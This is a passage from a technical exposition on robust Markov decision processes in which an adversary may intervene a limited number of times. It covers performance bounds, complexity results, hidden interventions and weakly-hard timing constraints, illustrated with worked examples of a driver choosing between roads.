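Always taking the safe road has a one-step damage of zero, so this version of the bound gives the missing 36 for three strikes. In a large problem, a planner can apply the bound to several candidate policies and keep the best guarantee. A cautious policy with a slightly lower nominal return often gives the best guarantee, because its smaller $\Delta_\pi$ matters more as $k$ grows.

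The closest published result is in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026), which studies attackers that distort what some members of a team observe. The team's policy is fixed, the attack lasts for the first $K$ steps, and the harm is a safety cost instead of a lost reward. The paper bounds the increase in cost by $(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$ times a one-step bound, which is also a maximum over all states. This attack has a fixed schedule, whereas an adversary with a count budget can choose when to act. Step 3 of the proof above shows that letting the adversary choose does not weaken the bound.

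Zhu and colleagues point out that the factor is close to $K$ when $K$ is much smaller than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$ as $K$ grows. With $\gamma=0.99$, ten interventions lower the value by at most about $9.6\Delta$, and any number of interventions lowers it by at most $100\Delta$.

The first bound's usefulness depends mainly on $\Delta$. If the agent recovers quickly from any disturbance, $\Delta$ is small and the bound shows that a few interventions cannot do much harm. If one intervention can trap the agent permanently, for example at the bottom of a cliff, $\Delta$ may be nearly as large as the whole return. The bound is then useless even for $k=1$, although a policy that stays away from the edge may still give a good guarantee.

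### How soon a large budget becomes as bad as no limit

The second bound runs in the other direction and limits what the agent gains from the budget. For state-action rectangular sets,

$$V_k\ \le\ V_{\text{rob}}+\gamma^k\,\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards possible in a single step.

An unrestricted adversary has a fixed table of choices, one for each state and action, against which no policy earns more than $V_{\text{rob}}$. An adversary with a budget of $k$ can follow this table for the first $k$ steps, after which the nominal model applies. The first $k$ steps are then identical to those under an adversary that follows the table forever. After that, the most the agent can gain over the unrestricted case is the difference between receiving $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ at every step. This difference, discounted back to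 the start, is the last term of the bound. *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems* (2020) uses the same estimate to limit how far ahead a robust planner must search. With rewards between 0 and 1, the steps after depth $d$ add at most $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$ to the value.

The fraction $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ is the full range of possible returns. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 interventions are enough to bring the gap between $V_k$ and $V_{\text{rob}}$ below 1% of that range, since $0.9^{44}$ is just under 0.01. With $\gamma=0.99$, it takes 459 interventions. The number needed is roughly $4.6/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when the budget is several times $1/(1-\gamma)$.

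A sharper version follows from the recursion. The adversary takes the smaller of two terms, so $v(s,k)$ cannot exceed the value of the game in which it must use an intervention immediately. That value is one pass of the robust Bellman equation applied to $v(\cdot,k-1)$. Repeating the argument $k$ times shows that $V_k$ is at most the result of $k$ robust passes that start from $v_0$. Each pass reduces the largest distance from the unrestricted values $v_{\text{rob}}$ by a factor of $\gamma$, and therefore

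$$V_k-V_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ \gamma^k\,\max_{s}\big[v_0(s)-v_{\text{rob}}(s)\big].$$

This replaces the range of all conceivable returns with the largest gap between the nominal and the unrestricted value, which may be much smaller. For the driver whose trips never end, with $\gamma=0.9$, the bounds compare with the exact guarantee as follows:

| Strikes $k$ | First bound: at least | Exact guarantee | Sharper second bound: at most | Simple second bound: at most |
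|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 150.0 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 92.4 | 141.0 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 86.2 | 125.6 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 83.6 | 119.0 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 60.0 | 73.9 | 94.9 |
| 44 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.0 |

The first bound is exact up to four strikes. At five strikes, the limit no longer helps the driver, but the upper bounds are still far above the true value. They approach it slowly because the adversary in the proof uses its budget immediately, even on safe trips, where a strike does nothing. A real adversary would save its strikes, and the threat of them would keep the driver on the safe road.

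Without discounting, the second bound is much weaker. In a run of $T$ steps, its last term becomes $(T-k)(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$. For six trips and three strikes, this gives an upper bound of 66, which is looser than the obvious limit of 60.

If the run also never ends, $V_k$ need not approach $V_{\text{rob}}$ as $k$ grows. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) studies games in which a controller either meets a requirement over an infinite run or fails, and disturbances occasionally override its moves. From some positions, the controller succeeds despite any finite number of disturbances but fails if they never stop, so no finite budget lowers the guarantee. In the paper's example, a father asks Alice to fetch water and may get angry if she sends her brother Bob. His anger is acceptable now and then but not infinitely often.

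### Two interventions can do what one cannot

It is tempting to assume that the first intervention does the most damage and later ones do less. That holds for the driver, but not in general. Suppose the agent receives 100 at the end of a run unless the adversary has disabled two safeguards. Each intervention can disable one safeguard, which then stays disabled, and the run has at least two steps. One intervention achieves nothing, while two destroy the whole payoff, so

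$$V_0=V_1=100,\qquad V_2=0 .$$

Suppose each intervention advances a counter, and the final payoff depends on the counter's final value. Then $V_k$ can follow any non-increasing sequence, depending on the payoffs chosen, including one that stays level for nine interventions and drops sharply at the tenth. So in an undiscounted run, the only general fact about the shape of the curve is that $V_k$ never increases with $k$.

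For their success-or-failure games, Neider and colleagues number each position by how many disturbances it takes to defeat the best controller. Positions that are already lost get 0, and the algorithm works outwards from them. A position from which one disturbance leads to a position numbered $n$ gets at most $n+1$, and a position from which the opponent can force play to one numbered $n$ without a disturbance gets at most $n$. The number is 2 with both safeguards working, 1 with one and 0 with none. If a position's number is finite, it is smaller than the number of positions in the game. In a game with 20 positions, a controller that can withstand 19 disturbances can therefore withstand any finite number of them.

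Damage can also build up gradually. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2018) analyses a remote monitor that has to extrapolate whenever a sensor reading fails to arrive. If the system's dynamics never shrink an existing error, each consecutive missed reading adds at least as much error as the one before.

An adversary that rates each intervention on its own would overlook the attack on the safeguards, because disabling the first safeguard does no harm by itself. The same difficulty arises when interventions are meant to help. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) considers a system that replaces some of a human chess player's moves. If the system may step in only once, choosing the move with the highest single-step value is optimal. If it may step in several times, that choice may not be the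 best, because the single-step value assumes that the human plays the rest of the game unaided. The shortcut may still work well in practice, since it beat the baseline methods in the chess experiments even when the system intervened up to half of the time. But this is not enough for a safety test, because a search that looks only one intervention ahead can miss a harmful combination.

If $V_1=V_0$, a planner knows only that no single intervention can lower the guarantee from the starting state. Similarly, $V_k=V_{k-1}$ does not show that larger budgets would cause no further loss. If $V_k=V_{\text{rob}}$, however, the ordering rules out further loss at any larger budget, as it does for the driver with six trips and three strikes. In the example with two safeguards, $V_1$ is 100 but $V_{\text{rob}}$ is 0, so some larger budget may be disastrous.

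The planner can also detect the danger from the one-step damage $\Delta$, provided that it is measured over all states. In the state with one safeguard left, a single intervention reduces the value by 100, so $\Delta=100$ and the first bound correctly gives no positive guarantee for $V_2$. If the planner had measured $\Delta$ only in the starting state, it would have been zero, and the bound would have put $V_2$ at 100. A small $\Delta$ over all states is much better evidence of safety than a small difference between $V_0$ and $V_1$, because it limits the total loss from $k$ interventions to at most $k\Delta$.

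### When each intervention does less than the last

If interventions change only the rewards and not the transition probabilities, each one lowers the guarantee by no more than the one before, so $V_k$ is convex in $k$. In this broad class of problems, the losses under small budgets therefore limit how much further larger budgets can lower the guarantee.

This too follows from the recursion, by working back from the last step. Fix the agent's action, and suppose that from the next step onwards the first, second and third interventions would reduce the agent's value by 9, 5 and 2. If an intervention now would reduce it by 6, the list becomes 9, 6, 5, 2, which is still in decreasing order. The other entries stay the same because changing a reward does not affect where the agent goes next. Averaging over possible next states preserves the decreasing order. So does the agent's choice of the best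 action, because the order means that the value is convex in the budget, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The argument fails for the safeguards because an intervention there changes the next state, and with it the damage that later interventions can do.

The driver's strikes affect only the pay for a trip. Over six trips, the successive losses are 10, 10 and 4, and when the trips never end they are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 and 5.6. In such problems the first intervention limits all the others:

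$$V_0-V_k\ \le\ k\,(V_0-V_1).$$

Option pricing has a close parallel. Ano (2026), in *Multiple Stopping Options on a Geometric Random Walk*, values a contract that lets an investor sell a stock at a fixed price on up to $m$ dates. Exercising a right pays the investor but does not move the stock price, much as a strike costs the driver a day's pay but does not change the roads. Ano proves that each additional right is worth no more than the previous one, and that $m$ rights are worth at most $m$ times the expected value of the best single payoff. This bound corresponds to $k\Delta$. No opponent adapts to the investor, so the result corresponds to an adversary facing a fixed policy.

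Two other results show that the effect of a larger budget depends on what the budget covers. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) models a planner with a budget for helpful interventions. Each extra unit of budget adds no more than the one before, and units beyond about half the number of steps add nothing. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) limits the size of the adversary's deviation instead of the number of deviations. Within one pass of the robust Bellman equation, increasing that budget reduces the agent's value by at most an amount proportional to the increase, at a rate the planner can compute from the current budget. No such rate exists for a count budget when interventions can change transitions, because with the two safeguards the agent loses nothing from the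 first intervention and everything from the second.

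## What if the agent cannot see when the adversary has acted?

The recursion for a count budget assumes that the adversary decides during the run when to intervene, and that the agent learns of each intervention immediately afterwards. Either assumption can fail without the other, and each affects the guarantee differently.

An adversary that adapts during the run can do more damage than one that fixes its plan in advance. Suppose a start state leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. Each gives a reward of 1, or 0 if the adversary acts there, and the adversary may act only once. An adaptive adversary waits until the agent arrives and acts in that state, so the guaranteed return is 0. A fixed-in-advance adversary must choose $s_1$ or $s_2$ before the run, and the agent reaches the other state half the time, so the guaranteed return is 1/2. With 100 equally likely states, the guaranteed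 return would still be 0 against the adaptive adversary but 0.99 against the fixed one. The agent makes no decisions in this example, so seeing when the adversary acts would not help it.

The reverse is true for the driver with three trips and one strike, who had to go fast on the first trip but still earned 4 if struck there. Keeping count raised this driver's guarantee from 20.8 to 22. If all the pay arrives after the last trip, the driver cannot tell whether the adversary struck the first one, and the best guarantee falls back to 20.8. The driver achieves this by taking both remaining trips fast with probability 0.6 and both on the safe road with probability 0.4. An adversary that must pick its trip in advance also limits this driver to 20.8, so the loss of 1.2 comes entirely from not seeing whether the adversary has struck.

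Mannor and colleagues study two of the four possible combinations: an adaptive adversary with an agent that sees every intervention, and a fixed-in-advance adversary with an agent that sees none. Neither model is always more pessimistic, since the fixed-in-advance model gives a higher guarantee with $s_1$ and $s_2$ but a lower one for the driver.

### Choosing the deviations before the run

In the fixed-in-advance model, the agent solves

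$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_k}R(\pi,p,r),$$

where $\mathcal{U}_k$ contains every choice of transition probabilities and rewards that departs from the nominal model in at most $k$ states. The adversary knows the policy, picks one member of $\mathcal{U}_k$, and keeps it for the whole run.

The budget now counts states instead of steps. A deviating state uses up one unit and may then behave abnormally on every visit. If all the driver's trips start from the same depot, one unit can ruin the fast road for every trip. The two adversaries are comparable only if the agent visits each state at most once, which a planner can arrange by treating "the depot on Monday" and "the depot on Tuesday" as different states. The fixed-in-advance model suits errors present from the start, such as a few wrong travel times on a map, while the adaptive model suits events such as storms.

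When the agent does revisit the same states, it may be able to discover what the adversary chose. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives nothing, but the agent does not know which. Policies in the standard theory depend on past states and actions, not on past rewards, so the agent can do no better than choose at random each time, for a return of 5 at $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that sees its rewards can try one action at random and switch if it gets nothing, which raises the guarantee to 9.5.

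As in the earlier example with a good and a bad state, the advantage would disappear if the adversary could choose mixtures. A budget of one deviation, counted per action, rules out the even mixture, in which both actions give a reward of 1/2, because both would have to deviate from their nominal reward of 1. Counting deviations can therefore make learning worthwhile. Wang and colleagues give a learning policy for rectangular sets when the adversary never changes its choice, and prove that it approaches the best possible return as $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows. Their result does not cover count budgets, which link the adversary's choices across states.

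### Why the worst case is hard to find

Mannor and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy in the fixed-in-advance model can guarantee a given return. This holds even if each state's uncertainty set is only a line segment, and whether or not the policy may randomise or use memory.

Their proof relies on Vertex Cover, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a network of points and links, it asks whether some $\ell$ points touch every link. A simplified form of a construction by Wu and colleagues shows how an adversary's problem can contain this one. The agent has no choices to make:

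1. From the start, the environment moves to one of $m$ link states, all equally likely.
2. A link state normally leads to a payoff of 1. If it deviates, it leads to one of the two points at the ends of the link.
3. A point state also normally leads to a payoff of 1. If it deviates, it leads to a payoff of 0.

To reduce the return to 0, the adversary must make all $m$ link states deviate and send each of them to a deviating point. A budget of $m+\ell$ is enough exactly when some $\ell$ points touch every link. If three links form a star, the centre touches all of them, so four deviations suffice. If they form a triangle, the adversary needs two points and therefore five deviations. With four, it can lower the return only to 1/3. An algorithm that computed the worst case quickly for every network could also be used to solve Vertex Cover quickly.

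The problem is hard because the adversary must commit in advance. An adaptive adversary needs only two interventions in any such network, because it can wait to see which link comes up, redirect to either end of it, and strike there, without working out which points the links share.

A small fixed budget also makes it easy to check a given policy. Once the deviating states are fixed, the adversary's remaining choices form a rectangular set, so a planner can try every combination of states. With 100 states, there are only 4,950 ways to choose two, but more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten. Even when a policy is easy to check, finding the best one can be hard, as the results for deterministic policies show.

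### Why uncertain rewards are easier

Mannor and colleagues show that when only the rewards can deviate, the agent can find an optimal randomised policy in polynomial time. This requires only that a linear function can be minimised quickly over each state's uncertainty set.

The reason is that the return is linear in the rewards. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is then

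$$R=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Changing a reward does not affect where the agent goes, so $\mu$ stays the same and the losses from different states add up. Against a fixed policy, the adversary ranks the states by how much loss it can cause in each and picks the top $k$. It cannot rank targets this way in the network of links and points, because striking a point gains it nothing unless some link leads there.

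The agent's own problem then becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Suppose that each reward can fall by at most $\delta(s,a)$, so that a deviation in state $s$ costs $\ell_s=\sum_a\delta(s,a)\mu(s,a)$. The sum of the $k$ largest losses equals the smallest value of $k\lambda+\sum_s\max\{\ell_s-\lambda,0\}$ over all $\lambda\ge0$. The agent therefore chooses $\mu$ and $\lambda$ to maximise

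$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\bar r(s,a)\;-\;k\lambda\;-\;\sum_s\max\{\ell_s-\lambda,\,0\},$$

subject to the linear conditions that make $\mu$ a possible pattern of visits. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\mu(s,a)$. It often randomises, because spreading the visits over more states leaves less for the adversary to take from any one of them. Grand-Clément notes a drawback of dropping rectangularity even in this easier setting: the best policy may depend on where the run starts.

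The adaptive model can also be hard to solve when rewards and transitions deviate together. Its recursion is fast only if each one-step minimisation is fast. When rewards depend on the next state, the expected reward multiplies uncertain transition probabilities by uncertain rewards. Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst combination can then be NP-hard, even for a single state. The 2012 model avoids this because its rewards depend only on the current state and action.

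### When the policy may not randomise

Wu and colleagues argue for finding the best deterministic policy, even where a randomised one would earn more, because a hospital would struggle to justify choosing treatments at random and pedestrians could not predict a self-driving car that randomised. In their simplest example, the best randomised policy chooses each of two actions with probability 1/2 and guarantees 1/2, while every deterministic policy guarantees only 0. Rounding a randomised policy to a deterministic one can therefore reduce its guarantee to 0.

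Their results, together with those for randomised policies, show how quickly the fixed-in-advance problem becomes harder. The budget here counts state-action pairs.

| What may deviate | Budget | Policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Any $k$ | Randomised | Polynomial time |
| Final rewards, two-step run | 1 | Deterministic | Strongly NP-hard, but nearly a fifth of the best guarantee is achievable in polynomial time |
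| Final rewards, longer runs | Any $k$ | Deterministic | No fixed fraction of the best guarantee is achievable in polynomial time, unless P = NP |
| Transitions | Any $k$ | Randomised | NP-hard |
| Transitions | 2 | Deterministic | NP-hard even to tell whether the best guarantee is above 0 |
| Transitions | Any $k$ | Deterministic | $\Sigma_2^p$-hard |

The two-step case is hard because it can encode 3-Partition, the problem of deciding whether $3n$ numbers can be split into $n$ groups of three with equal sums. Let the numbers be $b_1,\dots,b_{3n}$, with sum $nB$. The environment first moves to state $i$ with probability $b_i/(nB)$, and the agent then chooses one of $n$ final states. Each final state gives a reward of 1, but the adversary can reduce one of these rewards to 0. It picks the final state that the agent is most likely to reach. The agent reaches that state with probability at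 least $1/n$, so it can guarantee an expected reward of at most $1-1/n$. A deterministic policy achieves this only by dividing the numbers into groups with equal sums.

The numbers 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 sum to 40. Grouping the three sixes together gives sums of 18 and 22, and a guarantee of $18/40=0.45$. The groups 6, 7, 7 and 6, 6, 8 both sum to 20 and guarantee 0.5. A randomised policy gets 0.5 without having to find an equal split, by choosing a final state with a coin toss. The problem is called "strongly" NP-hard because it stays hard even if all the numbers are small.

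For this two-step case, Wu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves at least $1/(5+\varepsilon)$ of the best guarantee, for any chosen $\varepsilon>0$. It runs two methods and keeps the better policy. Let $G$ be the best guarantee and $L$ the amount that the adversary takes from the policy that achieves it. The methods work as follows, leaving out the small errors that $\varepsilon$ covers:

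- The knapsack method guesses which final state the adversary will strike and how much reward the best policy places there. It places at least that much there and maximises the reward everywhere else. If the adversary strikes elsewhere, the reward at the guessed state survives. This guarantees the smaller of $G$ and $L$.
- The assignment method limits how much reward any single final state can hold. It guarantees at least $\tfrac12(G+L)-2L$, which equals $\tfrac12G-\tfrac32L$.

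If $L$ is at least $G/5$, the knapsack method guarantees at least $G/5$. If $L$ is smaller, the assignment method guarantees more than $\tfrac12G-\tfrac3{10}G=G/5$.

It is unclear whether anything similar is possible for two-step runs with larger budgets. Wu and colleagues show that an algorithm guaranteeing a constant fraction would also yield such an algorithm for the Santa Claus problem, which asks how to share out presents so that the least happy child is as happy as possible. They describe whether the Santa Claus problem has such an algorithm as a long-standing open question.

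For longer runs, they rule out every constant fraction using a routing problem, which asks whether $\ell$ routes through a one-way network can connect each start to its own destination without sharing a junction. A deterministic policy picks one exit from each junction, so routes that meet stay together and cannot end at different destinations. The adversary can cancel the reward at all destinations but one, so the guarantee is the smallest expected reward at any destination. With suitable probabilities and rewards, the best guarantee is 1 if the routes exist and at most an arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$ otherwise. An algorithm that always achieved, say, a hundredth of the best guarantee could tell these two cases apart, and so solve an NP-hard problem.

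With uncertain transitions, the same hardness result holds when the adversary has only two deviations. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which the agent must set variables to true or false so that several statements all hold. The agent follows one of two routes through the MDP, each with probability 1/2. On one route it picks a term to satisfy each statement, and on the other it assigns a value to every variable. If the two sets of choices conflict, the adversary can use its first deviation to divert one route into a state on the other, and its second to send both to a payoff of 0. Some policy therefore has a positive guarantee exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether such a policy exists is thus NP-hard, so no approximation algorithm can exist unless P = NP.

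The last row of the table rules out the common workaround of giving an NP-hard problem to integer programming software, which can often solve large cases in practice. $\Sigma_2^p$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", where even checking a proposed choice may be hard. In the proof, the agent's policy determines which network of links and points the adversary must cover. Under standard complexity assumptions, no integer program of polynomial size can express such a problem. A program that listed every possible reply would be correct but could be exponentially large.

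### An adaptive adversary that the agent cannot see

The remaining difficult case is an adversary that adapts during the run and leaves no reliable sign of having acted. The augmented state is still $(s,d)$, but the agent sees only $s$, while the adversary sees both $s$ and $d$. The problem becomes a partially observed game.

Planners usually handle a hidden quantity by assigning a probability to each of its possible values and treating these probabilities, called a belief, as part of the state. To update the belief, they need to know how likely the hidden quantity is to change. Here the adversary chooses when $d$ changes, and its choice depends on the policy the agent is trying to compute. Grand-Clément analyses the reverse case, in which the adversary must act before it sees the current state. Against a fixed policy, that adversary can compute its belief exactly because it set the last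 transition probabilities itself, whereas an agent that cannot see interventions does not know which probabilities produced its current state.

The agent can still base its actions on the whole history of the run, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the run's length. With 50 states, there are nearly $10^{17}$ sequences of ten states.

It is much easier to check a policy than to find the best one. If the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$ that ignores the count, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP on the pairs $(s,d)$. A small change to the earlier recursion gives the guaranteed value for $d\ge1$:

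$$v^{\pi}_t(s,d)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\min\Big\{q^{\pi}_t(s,a,d;\bar p,\bar r),\ \min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}q^{\pi}_t(s,a,d-1;p,r)\Big\}.$$

Here $q^\pi_t$ is defined as before but uses the values $v^\pi_{t+1}$. The agent's policy replaces the maximum over actions, and the adversary still sees everything. A planner can therefore compute the exact guarantee of any such policy in polynomial time if each inner minimisation is fast. For the fixed-in-advance adversary, the same computation is NP-hard.

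The bounds from the previous section carry over as well. Let $V_k^{\text{hid}}$ be the best guarantee when interventions are hidden. For state-action rectangular sets and any stationary policy $\pi$,

$$\max\Big\{V_{\text{rob}},\ V^{\pi}-\Delta_\pi\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\Big\}\ \le\ V_k^{\text{hid}}\ \le\ V_k .$$

The upper bound holds because an agent that sees interventions can ignore them. The lower bounds hold because the policies that achieve them never use the count. If the upper and lower bounds are close, detecting interventions helps little. The original driver with six trips loses nothing by not seeing them, because for every budget either always going fast or always taking the safe road achieves the full guarantee.

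The closest later work is on teams. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies a team in which an attacker secretly controls some members and overwrites their actions. The other members learn over $K$ episodes, and each policy they use is evaluated under the worst attack on it, whether or not that attack occurred. In $H$-step episodes with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total shortfall grows no faster than $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The paper does not cover count budgets, and there appears to be no published method for computing the best policy against an adaptive adversary with a hidden count budget.

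### Telling an intervention from bad luck

A planner could avoid the hidden game if the agent could infer interventions from what happens. An outcome that is impossible under the nominal model shows that the adversary has acted. Outcomes that are merely very unlikely can cause false alarms, so Mannor and colleagues add one or two to the budget. This allowance seems about right for their shop simulation, where an average day brings 10 customers and an intervention is a rush of 20. Ordinary arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, so the probability of 20 or more customers on an ordinary day is about 0.35%. Over 100 ordinary days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 29%, of more than one about 5%, and of more than two about 0.5%.

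Extra budget does not help with interventions that the agent misses. Suppose an intervention raises a machine's chance of breaking down today from 1% to 20%. Four times out of five the machine keeps running, and the agent sees nothing unusual. The proposal therefore works only if an intervention, such as a rush, almost always produces an outcome that almost never occurs under the nominal model.

Missed strikes and false alarms can both lower the guarantee. If the three-trip driver fails to notice a strike on the first trip, the driver takes the safe road twice to guard against a strike that can no longer come, and finishes with 16 instead of the guaranteed 22. After a false alarm on the first trip, the driver goes fast twice and may finish with 20. Planning for one extra strike does not help in such a short run, because the driver would then take the safe road even after a real strike, and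 the guarantee would again be 16.

Grand-Clément objects to assuming that the agent can detect interventions, because the agent sees which state comes next but not the probabilities that produced it, and one outcome is usually compatible with many different probabilities. In the later extension of the model to other limits, the agent needs even more information. It must learn the full set of transition probabilities that the adversary chose at each state, including those for actions the agent did not take. Without this information, the agent cannot work out what the adversary may still do, so it cannot follow the optimal policy.

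This objection matters most when interventions change probabilities that the agent never observes directly, and much less when the agent can see them, as with road closures and storms. If the agent might miss interventions, a policy that ignores how many have occurred may be the better choice. For example, the three-trip driver's randomised plan keeps its guarantee however many strikes the driver fails to notice.

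## Which other limits on timing can be solved in the same way?

When the agent does see each intervention, adding a counter to the state works for many limits besides a fixed total. A run can be written as a string such as 0010010, with a 1 for each step at which the adversary intervenes and a 0 for every other step. A limit on timing determines which strings the adversary may produce. To plan under such a limit, the players need a memory $z$ with finitely many values. The current value of $z$ must determine whether the adversary may intervene now, and the current value and the adversary's decision must together determine the next value. Computer scientists call such a memory a finite automaton.

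Let $z_0$ be the memory after a step without an intervention, and $z_1$ the memory after a step with one. In a discounted run, the guaranteed values $v(s,z)$ satisfy the same equation as for the count budget, with $z_0$ in place of $d$ in the first term and $z_1$ in place of $d-1$ in the second. The second term drops out if the adversary may not intervene at $z$. As before, the problem over the augmented states is an ordinary sa-rectangular robust MDP. The work per pass grows in proportion to the number of values that $z$ can take, which differs greatly from one limit to another:

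| Limit | What the players must remember | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| At most $k$ interventions in total | Interventions left | $k+1$ |
| At least $g$ steps from one intervention to the next | Steps until the next one is allowed | $g$ |
| One attack window of $W$ consecutive steps | Steps left in the window | $W+1$ |
| At most $k$ in total, at least $g$ steps apart | Interventions left and steps to wait | $kg+1$ |
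| At most $m$ interventions in any $K$ consecutive steps | When each of the $m$ becomes available again | $\binom{K}{m}$ |

In a run of fixed length, finite memory is enough to track any limit, since the players could remember every step at which the adversary intervened. Over 100 steps, that could mean $2^{100}$ values. In an endless run, some limits need unbounded memory. For example, if interventions may never exceed a tenth of the steps so far, the adversary can save up any number of them, and no finite counter can track how many it has saved.

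### A minimum gap and a single window

With a minimum gap $g$, an adversary that intervenes at step $t$ must wait until step $t+g$ to intervene again, so $g=1$ imposes no limit. The memory is a countdown that is set to $g-1$ after an intervention and falls by one at each step until it reaches 0, when the adversary may intervene again.

Take the driver whose trips never end, with $\gamma=0.9$, a fast road that pays 10 (or 0 if struck) and a safe road that pays 6. If the driver always goes fast and the adversary strikes at every opportunity, the return is $100(\gamma-\gamma^g)/(1-\gamma^g)$. The driver compares this with 60 for the safe road:

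| Minimum gap $g$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Only one strike ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed return | 60 | 60 | 63.1 | 75.6 | 84.6 | 90 |

Forbidding strikes on consecutive trips does not help this driver. The fast road would then guarantee only 47.4, so the driver stays on the safe road as long as a strike is possible. A gap of 3 is enough to change the decision, even though the adversary can still strike infinitely often.

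A single attack window starts with the adversary's first intervention and lasts $W$ steps, during which the adversary may act as often as it likes. After that, the nominal model governs the rest of the run. The memory starts at $W$, stays there until the first intervention, and then falls by one at every step, whether or not the adversary acts. (If everyone knows the dates of the window in advance, the clock is the only memory needed.)

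An adversary confined to a window of $W$ steps can intervene at most $W$ times, so it can do no more harm than one with a count budget of $W$. It may do much less, because the agent learns from the first intervention that the next $W-1$ steps are dangerous. The driver then takes the safe road until the window closes. With a window of two trips the guarantee is 86.4, compared with 81 against two strikes that the adversary can time freely. For this driver, five separate strikes do as much damage as an unlimited number, but a window must last 19 trips for the adversary to do as much.

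### At most m interventions in any K steps

Engineers of real-time systems have studied this limit in detail. In a "hard" real-time system, a control program must finish every calculation by its deadline, while a "weakly hard" system tolerates a few misses. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool for checking the safety of weakly hard systems and defines a common form of the limit, in which at most $m$ of any $K$ consecutive executions may miss their deadlines. The tool looks for starting states from which a given system stays safe under every permitted pattern of misses. Solving a robust MDP means finding the policy that does best under the worst permitted pattern, but it requires the same memory of recent misses.

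To see how much memory this takes, treat the limit as $m$ interventions that each become available again $K$ steps after use. The adversary can use only one per step. If several are available at once, the second makes no difference until the next step, the third until the step after that, and so on. The waiting times can therefore be written as $m$ different numbers between 0 and $K-1$, and there are

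$$\binom{K}{m}=\frac{K!}{m!\,(K-m)!}$$

ways to choose them. For two misses in any three steps, the possibilities are $\{0,1\}$, $\{0,2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$. The software package WeaklyHard, which builds the smallest automaton for one or more such constraints, also produces three states in this case.

The number of values grows quickly. Two interventions in any 10 steps need 45 values, but five in any 50 need more than 2 million. For two in any 300, the formula gives 44,850, which matches the automaton of about 45,000 states in *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)* by de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio (2026). They describe the automaton's size as a notorious obstacle to verification. They therefore use a compressed automaton that accepts every permitted pattern and some forbidden ones, so a controller that is safe under all the patterns it accepts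 is also safe under the original limit. With this method, they verified systems for which existing tools gave no answer.

The same idea gives simple bounds for planning. A looser limit divides the run into blocks of $K$ steps and allows $m$ interventions in each. Every pattern that satisfies the original limit also satisfies this one, so a policy's guarantee against the looser limit also holds against the original. The memory needs only the position in the block and the number of interventions left, which take at most $K(m+1)$ values. For a limit of two interventions in any 300 steps, that is 900 values instead of 44,850. However, the looser limit allows four interventions in quick succession around a block boundary, so the resulting policy may be too cautious.

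The planner can also get an upper bound on the agent's guarantee by requiring at least $K/m$ steps between interventions. This restricts the adversary more than the original limit does, so the resulting guarantee is at least as high as the true one. For a limit of two interventions in any 300 steps, the gap is 150 steps, which takes 150 values to track. If the upper and lower bounds are close, the planner does not need to build the full automaton.

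### k-rectangular uncertainty sets

Mannor and colleagues proposed a general condition of this kind, called k-rectangularity, in their 2016 paper. They stated it in terms of the uncertainty set instead of strings of interventions, so it also covers limits unrelated to timing. The $k$ in that name is not the count budget, so it appears below as $\kappa$.

The condition applies to runs of fixed length in which the agent visits each state at most once. Suppose that the adversary has already chosen transition probabilities $P_{S_0}$ for a set of states $S_0$. For another set of states $S^*$, some choices may still be compatible with $P_{S_0}$ and others not. The compatible ones form the conditional projection of the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ onto $S^*$:

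$$\mathcal{P}_{S^*}(P_{S_0})=\big\{P_{S^*}:\ P_{S_0}\text{ and }P_{S^*}\text{ both belong to some single member of }\mathcal{P}\big\}.$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ is $\kappa$-rectangular if, for every $S^*$, at most $\kappa$ different conditional projections can arise, whatever $S_0$ is and whatever the adversary chose there. The number of different projections must be finite, but each may contain infinitely many choices.

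In an s-rectangular set, choices at some states never restrict those at others, so each $S^*$ has only one projection and $\kappa=1$. With a budget of $K$ deviations, what remains possible at $S^*$ depends only on how many deviations the adversary has already used. That number lies between 0 and $K$, so $\kappa=K+1$. If two states share one unknown probability that may take any value between 0 and 1, each value revealed at the first state leaves only that value possible at the second, so no finite $\kappa$ is enough.

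The agent plans with augmented states $(s,x)$, where $x$ is the conditional projection onto the states still to come. Grand-Clément gives the recursion as

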